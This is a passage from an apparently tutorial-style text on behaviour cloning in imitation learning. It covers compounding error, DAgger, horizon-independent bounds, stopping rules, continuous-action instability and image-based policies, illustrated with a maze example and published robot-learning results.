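1. It divides the demonstrations at random into two halves and copies the expert in every state that the first half contains.
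2. In the second half, it looks for runs that enter a state missing from the first half. It records how often these runs reach each state and take each action at every later step.
3. Among the policies that copy the first half, it chooses the one whose own runs would come closest to these frequencies. Because it knows P, it can calculate this without moving the robot.

Suppose a slippery floor occasionally carries the robot into b2, but only in the second half of the recordings. Under the maze's rules, moving down from b2 leads to b1, and every other move leaves the robot where it is. The recorded runs are back on the bottom row one step later, so a policy that goes down matches them well, while one that stays in b2 matches them poorly. The two policies would have the same likelihood on the first half alone.

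For a deterministic expert, the loss of reward falls from the order of |S|H²/N to |S|H^{3/2}/N, a factor of √H, which is ten for a run of 100 steps. It falls because the learner can now recover from a mistake. Rajaraman and colleagues illustrate this in their 2021 paper with a car that has left the road and must steer back, which requires knowing what the steering does. Pomerleau relied on similar knowledge when he used geometry to work out the steering for his shifted images. The 2021 paper also shows that MIMIC-MD can run in polynomial time and that, with three or more states, no algorithm can avoid the H^{3/2} factor in general.

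A learner can know the rules without knowing what the expert wants. Rajaraman and colleagues describe an environment in which the robot stays in its starting state for the whole run, and only the expert's action earns a reward. A learner that starts in an unseen state knows that no action will move it, but still has to guess which one the expert would take. The learner's expected loss is at least of the order |S|H/N. The method also needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, which is easy to write down for a small maze but much harder for a robot handling cloth or food.

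### Stopping in an unfamiliar state

A policy can also stop when it has no basis for choosing an action. He and colleagues built a simple version of this with a lookup table, which compares the current images with the recorded ones and replays the movement recorded with the closest match. If even the closest match is too different, the robot switches to a safe fallback. The table matched the diffusion policy on the 30 training positions and used less than one per cent of the memory.

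The similarity threshold for treating a scene as unfamiliar is hard to set. In one version of the table, a threshold of 0.75 flagged two of seven altered scenes, and the table gave the right movement in the other five. A threshold of 0.9 flagged all seven, so the robot would also have stopped in the five it could have handled.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) bases the decision on the tied policies themselves. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from a training environment and state-only recordings of the same expert in a test environment. The two environments may have completely different dynamics. The basic version of the method assumes that the expert is deterministic and that its policy belongs to Π, the set of policies the learner can represent (realisability).

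The SeqRejectron algorithm finds all policies in Π that match every recorded action. The expert must be one of them. It picks one of these policies to control the robot and a small number of others as validators, and stops the robot as soon as any validator would act differently. If Π contains every possible lookup table, the matching policies disagree in every unseen state, so a full set of validators would stop the robot as soon as it entered b2. With a narrower Π, all the matching policies may agree in some unseen states, and the robot can safely continue in those states.

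Checking every tied policy would be impractical and would stop the robot too often. Goel and colleagues use a symmetry argument to prove that a few validators are enough. Suppose K validators and one further policy are drawn at random from the same distribution. Each of the K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in control, so the probability that the further policy disagrees before all the validators do is at most 1/(K + 1). To extend this guarantee to every tied policy, including the unknown expert, the algorithm uses the test recordings to choose the distribution from which it draws the validators. The number of validators it needs depends on the error it is allowed, not on the length of the run.

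The guarantee is that, with high probability, the policy rarely stops in the training environment, and its expected cost before stopping in the test environment is close to what the expert would have incurred up to the same point. With n recordings of each kind, both the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the highest possible cost of a run, shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n). For a lookup table, log|Π| is |S| log|A|, so the number of states again matters much more than the number of actions.

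The guarantee does not ensure that the robot will finish its task in the test environment, where it may stop very often. Stopping may be dangerous, for example for a van at speed, so Goel and colleagues also analyse a version that hands control to the expert. If the expert is not in Π, the bounds include an extra term that grows with the square root of the mismatch, which is the probability that the best policy in Π departs from the expert at some point in a run. A mismatch of one per cent therefore contributes about ten per cent, before constants.

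Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated moon lander, with 30 demonstrations in still air, 30 state-only recordings in wind and three validators. At a suitable threshold, the policy almost never handed over control in still air but often did in wind, which kept the cost below that of plain cloning. They chose the validators with a faster heuristic that the proof does not cover.

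## How one mistake leads to more unfamiliar states

A clone needs to know what to do in b2 only if it leaves the expert's route. Real clones do leave it, because training seldom produces an exact copy of the expert. One wrong move can then take the robot to a state where another wrong move is more likely. Researchers call the resulting growth in total loss *compounding error*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can grow with the square of the length of the run.

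### From an error rate to a quadratic bound

Suppose that the expert is deterministic and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the clone's error rate in the states the expert visits, meaning the average probability per step that it chooses a different action from the expert. The clone's expected total cost over H steps then exceeds the expert's by at most

min{H, εH²}.

The argument follows the run up to the first mistake:

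1. Until then, the clone has acted exactly as the expert would, so it is in a state the expert would have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the clone's error rate in the expert's states at that step.
2. The values of εₜ add up to Hε, so the probability of any mistake during the run is at most Hε.
3. After the first mistake, the clone may be in states that ε doesn't cover. At worst it loses all the remaining steps, of which there are at most H.

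Multiplying the probability by the worst possible loss gives εH². The other limit is H, because a run has only H steps to lose.

For example, a clone with a one per cent chance of a mistake at every step of a 100-step run has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of making at least one. Rajaraman and colleagues give a sum for the average loss when the clone never recovers. If the chance of a mistake is ε at each of H steps, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the clone loses that step and all later ones, which is H − t + 1 steps. In this example, the average loss is about 37 steps. If each mistake lost only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be one step.

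| Steps in a run | Chance of at least one mistake | Steps lost if the clone never recovers | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 30 | 26% | 4.2 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 300 | 95% | 206 | 3 | 300 |

When the policy cannot recover from a mistake, tripling the length of a short run multiplies the loss by about eight or nine. The growth slows in long runs because almost every run already contains a mistake.

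The bound for 100 steps is 100 rather than 37 because it also covers clones whose mistakes come early. A clone that always goes wrong at the first step, but would copy the expert perfectly in every later state on the route, has the same error rate of one per cent but loses all 100 steps. The same error rate can therefore result in a loss of one step or of 100.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which quadratic growth occurs. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. The formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a program that, once wrong, stays wrong until a second mistake happens to correct it. With a training error of one per cent, it gets about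 29 of 100 items wrong on average.

### Recoverability

The effect of a mistake depends partly on how easily an expert could repair it. Suppose the learner takes one wrong action and then hands control to the expert for the rest of the run. Ross and colleagues write u for the largest extra cost this can cause. If u is small compared with H, the task is *recoverable*. Going up from b1 in the maze adds two steps, one into the dead end and one back out. In Rajaraman and colleagues' environment with the trap, the expert can't get out either, so u can be as large as H.

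If ε′ is the learner's error rate in the states that it visits itself, its expected extra cost is at most uHε′. To prove this, Ross and colleagues start with a run in which the learner makes every decision. They then give the expert the last decision, then the last two, and so on until the expert makes them all. Each change replaces one of the learner's actions, with the expert in control afterwards, so it reduces the cost by at most u, and only if the learner and the expert would have acted differently. With u = 2, H = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, the extra cost is at most two steps.

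This bound uses ε′, whereas BC training only aims to reduce ε. In runs of 20 steps, the clone that goes up at b1 one time in ten has an error rate of 0.1/20, or 0.5 per cent, in the expert's states. If it goes down from b2, its error rate in its own states is nearly the same, and it reaches the goal about 0.2 steps late on average. If it instead hits the wall in b2 until the run ends, ε′ rises to 9.5 per cent. Each such run loses the 12 steps the expert would have spent at the goal, which averages 1.2 steps over all runs. The maze is equally recoverable in both cases, but the eight recorded pairs don't include the move that repairs the mistake.

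### DAgger

Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to obtain these missing moves. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording as in BC.
2. The learner's current policy performs the task, while the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the policy reaches.
3. The learner adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
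4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

In the maze, the first clone sometimes enters b2, where the expert's answer is "down". The next policy trains on the pair of b2 and "down". In one variant, the expert makes some of the moves in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't waste time in states that a better one would never enter.

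The guarantee comes from online learning, where a learner makes a series of choices and learns its loss after each one. A method is *no-regret* if its average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. In DAgger, each choice is a policy, and its loss is its error in the states it visited. With a suitable loss function and about uH rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors), at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uHε_best plus a constant, where ε_best is the error of the best single policy on the states collected in all the rounds. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the learner can represent a policy that does well in those states.

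Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space and that the kart can fall off. A linear controller steered the kart from images of 25 by 19 pixels, and a human gave the correct steering. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 pairs of images and steering commands. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps, because most laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off.

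In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, and the cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations didn't show how to get over one from right beside it. Adding 5,000 pairs per round did little to improve plain cloning, but DAgger's policies reached those positions during training and learned how to get out.

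### Does cloning have to suffer quadratic growth?

Ross and Bagnell's bound limits how much a policy with a given error rate can lose, but doesn't establish what error rate BC will achieve with a given number of demonstrations. In an example they constructed, a policy with error rate ε loses on the order of εH². Rajaraman and colleagues point out that BC loses nothing in the same environment after a single demonstration, because it doesn't select the policies that would do badly there.

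Foster, Block and Misra approached the question by starting from the number of demonstrations. They consider a deterministic expert and a learner that chooses from a finite set of policies Π by maximum likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of reward is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N,

where R is the range of the total reward in a run and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. If a run earns one point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, R is 1 however long the run is. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly, but not quadratically.

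The proof has three steps:

1. Maximum likelihood finds a policy whose whole runs have nearly the same distribution as the expert's. Each demonstration is one sample from the expert's distribution, and there are only |Π| candidate distributions, however long the runs are. The squared Hellinger distance, obtained by adding up (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))² over all possible runs τ, is at most of the order log(|Π|/δ)/N. P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities of the run under the expert and the learner.
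2. A deterministic expert never produces a run that departs from its own policy, so P(τ) is zero for every run in which the learner departs from it. Each such run adds its full probability Q(τ) to the squared distance. The probability that the learner departs at any point is therefore no greater than the squared distance.
3. A run without a departure earns exactly what the expert would have earned. A run with one loses at most R. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the probability of a departure.

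The third step keeps Ross and Bagnell's pessimistic assumption that the learner may lose everything after one mistake. The improvement comes from measuring the probability of a departure directly instead of multiplying the error per step by H.

A policy with a one per cent chance of a mistake at each step would match the expert throughout a 100-step demonstration only 37 per cent of the time. It would match ten such demonstrations with probability 0.37¹⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. Even if Π contained 1,000 such policies, the chance that any of them would match all ten is at most about four per cent. If the demonstrations were only ten steps long, the same policy would match all ten 37 per cent of the time. Longer demonstrations contain more decisions, so fewer are needed to rule out a faulty policy. The table above, however, keeps the error rate at one per cent for every run length.

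### The assumptions behind the bound

The bound relies on realisability, meaning that Π contains the expert's policy. If it doesn't, even the best policy in Π may depart from the expert in almost every run, however many demonstrations there are. The first step of the proof would then give only the candidate closest to the expert, which could still be far away.

The bound also depends on how |Π| changes with the length of the run. If the policy uses the same parameters at every step, Π is no larger for long runs than for short ones. If it has a separate rule for each step, log|Π| is proportional to H. With rewards at every step, R is also proportional to H, so the bound again grows quadratically with H.

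This is why there is no conflict with the worst-case bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, which is of the order |S|H²/N. In their environment, the expert's action in a given state may differ from one step to the next. A learner that sees the expert's action in a state at step 3 can't infer the action in the same state at step 4, so longer demonstrations add more actions to learn as well as more data.

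A lookup table for the five-by-five maze illustrates the difference. It allows 4²⁴ policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 33. With δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of R after about 3,000 demonstrations. If the table had a separate entry for each of 20 steps, the same guarantee would require about 54,000. Both numbers are far more than this maze needs, because the guarantee has to cover every possible expert and every starting point.

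So even though the bound doesn't depend on the horizon, it can still require a lot of data. A network with a million weights, each stored as one of 256 values, has a log|Π| of about 5.5 million, and guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of R would take about 440 million demonstrations. Trained networks often do well with far fewer, so counting possible policies is a crude measure of how much data they need. But the bound still has to include some measure of how flexible the policy class is, because a class that contains every lookup table also contains all the tied policies that disagree in b2.

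### Experts that act at random

The rate is slower when the expert's choices are partly random. The general bound of Foster and colleagues then falls roughly as R√(log|Π|/N), so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. A random expert may take different actions in the same state, so a single unexpected action from the learner no longer shows that its policy is wrong.

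Suppose the learner knows that the expert goes up at a junction with probability either 0.51 or 0.49. The learner needs a few thousand recorded decisions to tell these two policies apart with any confidence. If up is the better move and the expert's true probability is 0.51, a learner that picks the other policy loses reward on average. With N recorded decisions, a gap of about 1/√N between the two probabilities is still hard to detect, so the loss can also shrink as slowly as 1/√N.

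Rajaraman and colleagues' faster rate for lookup tables still holds, because the errors in copied frequencies cancel out in the average reward. This cancellation does not happen for a learner that must choose between the two fixed policies.

### When asking the expert helps

Asking the expert during training has no advantage in the worst case, as the environment with the trap showed. Foster and colleagues similarly conclude that, without further assumptions about the policy class Π, an interactive method can't improve on BC with the log loss, even in some environments where mistakes are easy to repair. This doesn't contradict the DAgger experiments, since a method can help on particular tasks without improving the worst case.

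Cloning probably did so badly in those experiments partly because the learner's policy class didn't contain the expert's policy. The kart's controller was a linear function of 475 pixels, which probably couldn't reproduce a human's steering however many laps it trained on. In Super Mario Bros., the expert had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact results of future moves, while the learner received only features of the recent images and its own recent actions. DAgger can't expand the policy class, but it trains the policy on the states its own mistakes lead to, so the policy can use its limited capacity there.

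A scheduling experiment supports this explanation. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) used optimisation programs as experts to train policies that assigned patients to physicians under random arrivals and limited capacity. DAgger gave a worthwhile improvement mainly when the expert had information about future arrivals that was unavailable to the learner. When the expert lacked this information, policies generalised well after a single round of cloning. The best policies came from an expert that planned for several possible futures, so choosing a suitable expert could matter more than querying it repeatedly.

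Foster and colleagues tested the effect of run length by training clones on expert runs of different lengths in an Atari game and in Walker2d, a simulator in which a two-legged body has to walk. After accounting for the scale of the rewards, they found that the loss for a given number of demonstrations was largely independent of run length. Longer runs helped in the Atari game, possibly because each demonstration contained more state-action pairs. Quadratic growth is therefore not inevitable in practice, although two environments are too few to establish how common it is.

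### Continuous actions

All these bounds count the steps or runs in which the learner's action differs from the expert's. That works for discrete actions such as up, down, left and right, but a learned steering angle will almost never equal the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a learner that estimates a function with a limited slope from N exact samples. The learner's error can shrink to the order of 1/N, but its probability of predicting a new value exactly remains zero. A bound based on exact agreement therefore gives no useful guarantee for a deterministic expert with continuous actions.

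The effect of a small error depends on whether it grows or fades over later steps. A system is *exponentially stable* if the effect of a disturbance shrinks at least as fast as ρᵗ after t steps, up to a constant factor, for some ρ below 1. Simchowitz and colleagues construct smooth, deterministic systems in which cloning errors grow exponentially, even though the systems are exponentially stable both when left alone and when the expert controls them.

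Let ε_N be the rate at which the best achievable error in the expert's states shrinks with N demonstrations. For any method that returns a "simple" policy, there is a system in the family on which its expected extra cost is at least a constant times

1.05^H · ε_N,

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A policy is simple in this sense if its average action is a smooth function of the current state and any random noise has the same distribution everywhere. This includes ordinary regression and the Gaussian policy with a fixed width. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from recorded data, as long as the learner has no further contact with the system or the expert and doesn't know the system's rules.

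The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. In both, the expert stays on a line, and x is a small sideways deviation from it. With one choice of constants, and with the learner copying the expert along the line, the next sideways deviation is

- 1.5x + a in system A,
- −0.875x + a in system B,

where a is the learner's sideways action. The expert would remove a deviation in a single step, with a = −1.5x in system A and a = 0.875x in system B. But since the expert never leaves the line, the recordings contain neither correction. Near the line, a smooth policy acts roughly like a = kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + k in system A and by k − 0.875 in system B. The best compromise is k = −0.3125, which makes both factors 1.1875 in size. Any other choice makes one of them larger. In at least one of the systems, a small deviation therefore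 grows by at least 19 per cent per step, or about 31 times over 20 steps.

Both systems would settle down if the learner did nothing. System A would do so because the position along the line damps the sideways movement. Copying the expert's actions on the line cancels that effect. The learner must therefore either copy the expert poorly on the line or risk instability beside it. The initial deviation comes from a separate part of the system, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the demonstrations determine only approximately.

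Simchowitz and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on a system of this type. As they trained a regression policy, its loss on held-out demonstrations fell, meaning it matched the expert's recorded actions more closely, but it performed worse when run. Diffusion policies did better than regression, but over long runs random actions did better than any learned policy, because the system damped the effects of the random actions.

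The lower bound does not cover policies whose noise depends on the state, or policies that use earlier states as well as the current one. Both can avoid exponential growth in this construction. But if the system may be unstable without the expert's control, every method that learns only from the demonstrations has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times 2^H · ε_N, up to a fixed ceiling, whatever kind of policy it uses. This theorem requires the state's dimension to grow at least in proportion to log H.

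These are worst-case results, so they don't contradict the success of clones in Walker2d, where the actions are also continuous. A learner that knows the system's rules can restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Demonstrations can also help by covering a wide enough range of states. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain BC avoids exponential growth in error if the expert can stabilise the system, the expert's states are spread smoothly around its route, and the expert and the learner are both smooth and deterministic. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's is then at most the error on the expert's states multiplied by a factor that grows linearly with H, plus a term for the rare states near the edge of the spread.

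### Disturbing the expert on purpose

An expert that performs a task well may stay too close to its route to provide such data. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) study adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations to widen the range of recorded states. The noise pushes the system off the route, and the recording shows how the expert brings it back. In the maze, this would mean occasionally moving the robot up from b1 when the expert had chosen to move right, then recording the expert's move down from b2.

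Zhang and colleagues prove that adding noise during the demonstrations prevents errors from growing exponentially, under suitable smoothness conditions and provided the expert can stabilise the system. The noise need only move the system in the directions that wrong actions would move it, because those are where the learner needs examples of recovery. If the system is stable by itself, they prove that predicting action chunks is enough, without adding noise to the demonstrations.

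Unlike DAgger, noise injection keeps the expert in control instead of an unfinished policy, and it needs only one round of data collection. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, Zhang and colleagues found that sufficiently strong noise improved cloning about as much as more elaborate methods that alternate between training and data collection. In Humanoid, a simulated task with a human-shaped body, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise because its early policies controlled the body poorly, so the expert had to label states of little use to a competent policy.

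## How image inputs add to the shortage of data

A lookup table can use a demonstration only when the robot returns to a recorded state. This happens often in a maze with 100 positions but hardly ever with camera pictures, because two pictures of the same position seldom agree in every pixel. The same demonstrations therefore cover a smaller share of the inputs a policy may receive. For a neural network, how much smaller depends on which differences between pictures change its output.

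### How many pictures there are

CarRacing is a simulated driving task in which the policy receives a colour image of the car and track from above, measuring 96 by 96 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image has 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 values. If each value has 256 possible levels, there are 256^27,648 possible images, or about 10^66,583, and no dataset could contain a noticeable fraction of them.

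But this number is a poor guide to how many demonstrations a policy needs, because nearly all of these images are random speckle that no camera would produce. With a fixed camera and fixed lighting, a simulator draws one picture for each state, so a maze with 100 positions has 100 pictures at any resolution. Doubling the height and width of the image quadruples the number of values but adds no new states.

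A real camera adds noise, so practically every picture is new. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share would be close to 100 per cent, and a lookup table would be useless. Yet cloned policies do work from images. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) trained policies for CarRacing and tested them on 100 new tracks. Their best clone scored 794 on average after 20 demonstrations, while the expert scored 913. The same kind of policy scored 161 after one demonstration. In *Behavior Cloning for Active Perception with Low-Resolution Egocentric Vision* (2026), a robot learned from eight demonstrations to turn towards a plant on its left or right and close its gripper once.

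### Differences that do not affect the right action

A better measure is the number of visual differences that change the network's output but not the right action. A ten-by-ten maze with a fixed layout has 100 positions. If the walls can have four colours, the lighting five levels and the camera three angles, there are 60 settings and so 6,000 pictures of those 100 positions. Demonstrations recorded under one setting contain at most 100 of these pictures, or one sixtieth, even if the expert visits every position.

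Varying the settings during recording helps, but a lookup table of pictures would still need far more data than a lookup table of positions. Suppose that every position and setting is equally likely and that the recordings contain 500 independent visits. A new visit then has a 0.7 per cent chance of being to an unseen position, but a 92 per cent chance of producing an unseen picture. Reducing the chance of an unseen picture to 0.7 per cent would take 30,000 visits, 60 times as many.

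A network usually falls somewhere between these two tables:

| What affects the network's output | Inputs it treats as different | Share unseen after 500 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 100 | 0.7% |
| Position and lighting | 500 | 37% |
| Position, lighting and camera angle | 1,500 | 72% |
| Position, lighting, camera angle and wall colour | 6,000 | 92% |

The table is a simplification, because a real network can respond strongly to one difference between inputs and weakly to another. The number of inputs a network treats as different depends on the network and its training, so you can't work it out from the image size alone. A smaller number isn't always better. A network that treated b1 and b2 as the same input would have fewer inputs to learn, but it couldn't learn the different moves the two cells need.

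### Learning to see and to act from the same labels

A policy that receives a picture instead of the robot's position must learn where the robot is as well as which move to make, and the recordings don't label its position. In the maze, each label is one of four moves and carries at most two bits of information, while identifying one of 100 positions takes about 6.6 bits. Many positions share the label "right", so a network can predict that label correctly without telling those positions apart.

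Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, compared learning both skills with learning only one. They used reinforcement learning to train an expert for each of five simulated tasks, giving it the exact positions and velocities of the objects. They recorded 10,000 episodes per task and cloned the expert's actions, once from camera images and once from the full state. They also trained a network to estimate the object positions and velocities from images, and the original expert chose its actions from these estimates. The clones and the state estimator trained for 40,000 steps each. The figures are success rates in per cent.

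| Task | Actions cloned from images | Actions cloned from state | State estimated from images, expert kept | Expert with true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a sphere to a goal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 96.2 |
| Push a cube to a goal | 5.4 | 45.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Roll two spheres on a tray with spiral walls | 36.4 | 23.6 | 90.0 | 96.8 |
| Roll two spheres on an open tray | 11.5 | 4.4 | 28.9 | 84.6 |
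| Turn a cube in a robot hand | 0.7 | 0.4 | 79.2 | 82.6 |

In the first two tasks, replacing the state with images lowered the clones' scores by 35 and 40 percentage points. In the last task, cloning failed even with the exact state, so images can't be the main problem. On the trays, the clones did better with images. Shcherba and colleagues suggest this is because the state contains the spheres' positions but not the geometry they must pass through, which every image shows. However, with three times as many training steps, the state-based clone's score on the spiral tray rose from 23.6 to 83.2 per cent, so much of its disadvantage there came from slow learning.

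The system that kept the expert had two advantages over the clones. It didn't have to learn control, and its training data included 12 to 36 numbers describing the objects at every step. To separate these advantages, Shcherba and colleagues also trained the estimator using only the error in the expert's resulting actions. The estimator still had to learn only perception, but now from action labels alone. On the sphere task, one of three runs reached 94.6 per cent and the other two stayed below 6 per cent. No run on the other four tasks succeeded.

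The successful run located the sphere with a median error of 0.83 centimetres, compared with 1.37 for the estimator trained on true positions. The action labels for this task therefore contained enough information to learn perception, but training usually failed.

The images can also provide a training signal. *Model-based Behavioral Cloning with Future Image Similarity Learning* (Wu, Piergiovanni and Ryoo, 2019) trained a network to predict the next camera image from the current image and an action. Another network learned to judge how closely a predicted image matched what the expert would see next, and the robot took the action with the best predicted match. Each recorded step supplied a whole image to learn from as well as an action, without any new demonstrations. However, most of an image may show walls and floor that don't affect the action.

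### What a single image leaves out

More demonstrations can't help with information that the image doesn't contain. Suppose a bridge over the maze hides two cells from the camera. The expert moves up from one and right from the other, and visits them equally often. The pictures are identical, so the best prediction is up and right with probability 0.5 each, and the loss can't fall below 0.69 nats. In general, the policy with the lowest loss is

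π(a|o) = Σₛ P(s|o) π_E(a|s),

where P(s|o) is the probability that the expert was in state s when the camera recorded picture o. A larger dataset only makes the estimate of this average more accurate.

A real robot can also block its own camera's view. Gao and colleagues point out that an arm can hide the object it is reaching for, and that a gripper can be closed without holding the object securely.

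A single frame of CarRacing also doesn't show the car's speed, which affects whether to brake before a bend. Petrazzini and Antonelo therefore gave their policies the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale. A network can estimate speed from how far the track has moved between frames. But the earlier frames also add differences between inputs that don't affect the right action, and some of these differences can mislead the policy.

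### An early test on video games

Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, tested how well cloning from pixels could play without engineering for each game. They used a small convolutional network to predict, from one frame at a time, which buttons a human player had pressed. They left out earlier frames because of the risk of misleading correlations.

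The policies for three Atari games and a simple scenario in the shooter Doom scored above 20 on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human reference score. The Ms. Pac-Man policy scored below five, and the Video Pinball policy did worse than random play. The policies for six modern games each learned from about an hour of human play. Only two clearly beat random play, and all six scored below 15.

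More data raised scores surprisingly little. In Ms. Pac-Man, a policy trained on 28,330 frames from the two best runs scored 515 points, and one trained on 2.8 million frames scored 774. The human reference was about 12,900. In Space Invaders, 20,112 frames gave 193 points and four million gave 190. However, the larger datasets included many weaker players, so the play in them was worse on average. In Q*bert, training on only the best five per cent of runs raised the score from barely above random play to more than 20 per cent of the human reference.

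Other faults kept the scores down. Human players react late, so a recorded action may be a response to an earlier frame than the one stored with it. Matching each action to the frame 83 milliseconds earlier raised the scores in three Atari games. Kanervisto and colleagues also shrank most of the modern games from 1280 by 720 pixels to 160 by 90. This reduces the number of input values, but it can make small objects disappear and may remove differences that matter. Since no policy in the study received the game's internal state, the results can't show how much of the shortfall came from using images.

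### The same demonstrations with and without images

A fairer comparison trains the same method on the same demonstrations and changes only the input. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, using robomimic, a set of robot tasks and human demonstrations that became a standard benchmark. Both kinds of policy used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, and both received the position of the robot's hand and gripper. One also received the exact positions of the objects, while the other received camera images instead.

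With 200 demonstrations from one skilled operator, the two inputs often gave similar results. On Square, where the robot places a square nut on a rod, success was 84 per cent from state and 82 per cent from images. On Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, it was 71 and 72 per cent. With 300 demonstrations of Transport from six operators of mixed skill, success was 65 per cent from state and 42 per cent from images. On Tool Hang, an assembly task that requires great precision, it was 19 per cent from state and 67 per cent from images. The image-based policies trained for 300,000 steps and the state-based ones for 200,000, so the comparison wasn't exact. The state-based results seem reliable, as *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) reproduced several of them to within seven percentage points.

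Pomponi, Baraldo and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMimicGen*, found a much larger disadvantage for images when the objects could start in many places. Their program turned one or two human demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones for each version of a task. Recurrent policies trained on these had the following success rates:

| Task | Starting positions | From state | From images |
|---|---|---|---|
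| Stack two blocks | 16 × 16 cm region | 98.0% | 76.0% |
| Stack two blocks | 40 × 40 cm region | 99.3% | 71.3% |
| Square | Nut in a small region, rod fixed | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Square | Nut and rod in large regions | 94.0% | 50.7% |
| Square | Larger regions, rod also rotated | 84.7% | 37.3% |
| Put a mug in a drawer | Mug in a small region, drawer fixed | 98.7% | 79.3% |
| Put a mug in a drawer | Mug and drawer both vary | 96.7% | 58.7% |

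Every row used 1,000 demonstrations, which remained nearly enough for the state-based policies as the range of positions grew, but not for the image-based ones. Two details of the training probably widened the gap. The state-based policies used a learning rate ten times as high, because this sped up their training. The policies also had to predict absolute hand positions, and Pomponi and colleagues report that relative movements are easier to learn from images. But these choices applied to every row, so they don't by themselves explain why the gap grew with the range of positions.

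In newer tests on the robomimic tasks, policies using images have done as well as those using state, or better. In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) used a form of regression that gives less weight to examples with very large errors. Averaged over nine tasks, their convolutional network succeeded in 95 per cent of runs with either input, while their transformer succeeded in 88 per cent with state and 96 per cent with images. These figures use the best checkpoint of each training run, but the averages over the last ten checkpoints show the same pattern.

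The results for single tasks were less consistent. On Transport with mixed operators, where state inputs had given better results in 2021, the transformer succeeded in 36 per cent of runs with state inputs and 86 per cent with images. On Tool Hang, where images had given better results, both of Zhou and colleagues' networks did better with state inputs. A large gap on one task can therefore come from the network or the training method rather than the input.

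Low-dimensional inputs can also make learning harder, partly because policies can be sensitive to how their features are scaled. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the hand's velocity, or the positions and velocities of the joints, to the input, success rates fell in relative terms by 49 to 88 per cent for state-based policies but by only two to 29 per cent for image-based ones. They suspect that the policies overfitted to information the tasks don't require. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026), policies that used only images averaged a 70 per cent success rate over five tasks, compared with 59 per cent when the researchers simply added the robot's own state. A few unhelpful numbers can therefore harm a policy more than thousands of pixels do, which is another reason not to judge a task's difficulty by the size of its input.

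### Pretrained visual encoders

An *encoder* is the part of a policy that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. The usual way to reduce what a policy must learn from the demonstrations is to start with a *pretrained* encoder, which has already learned to do this from a large collection of other images.

An encoder's features depend on how it was trained. According to Gao and colleagues, CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, which helps a policy connect the word "cup" with a cup in an image. DINOv2 learns from images without captions and keeps more detail about parts, such as a handle. R3M learns from videos of people handling objects, so its features also reflect how a scene changes over time. None of these encoders supplies the robot's actions, and a feature that marks the handle doesn't determine which grasp would work.

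In the maze, a good encoder might produce nearly the same features for one position under all five lighting conditions. The demonstrations would then need to cover fewer than 6,000 separate inputs. But the encoder must also preserve the small difference between images of a robot in b1 and in b2, and that difference might not have mattered in its original training. Even with good features, someone still has to show the robot that the way out of b2 is down.

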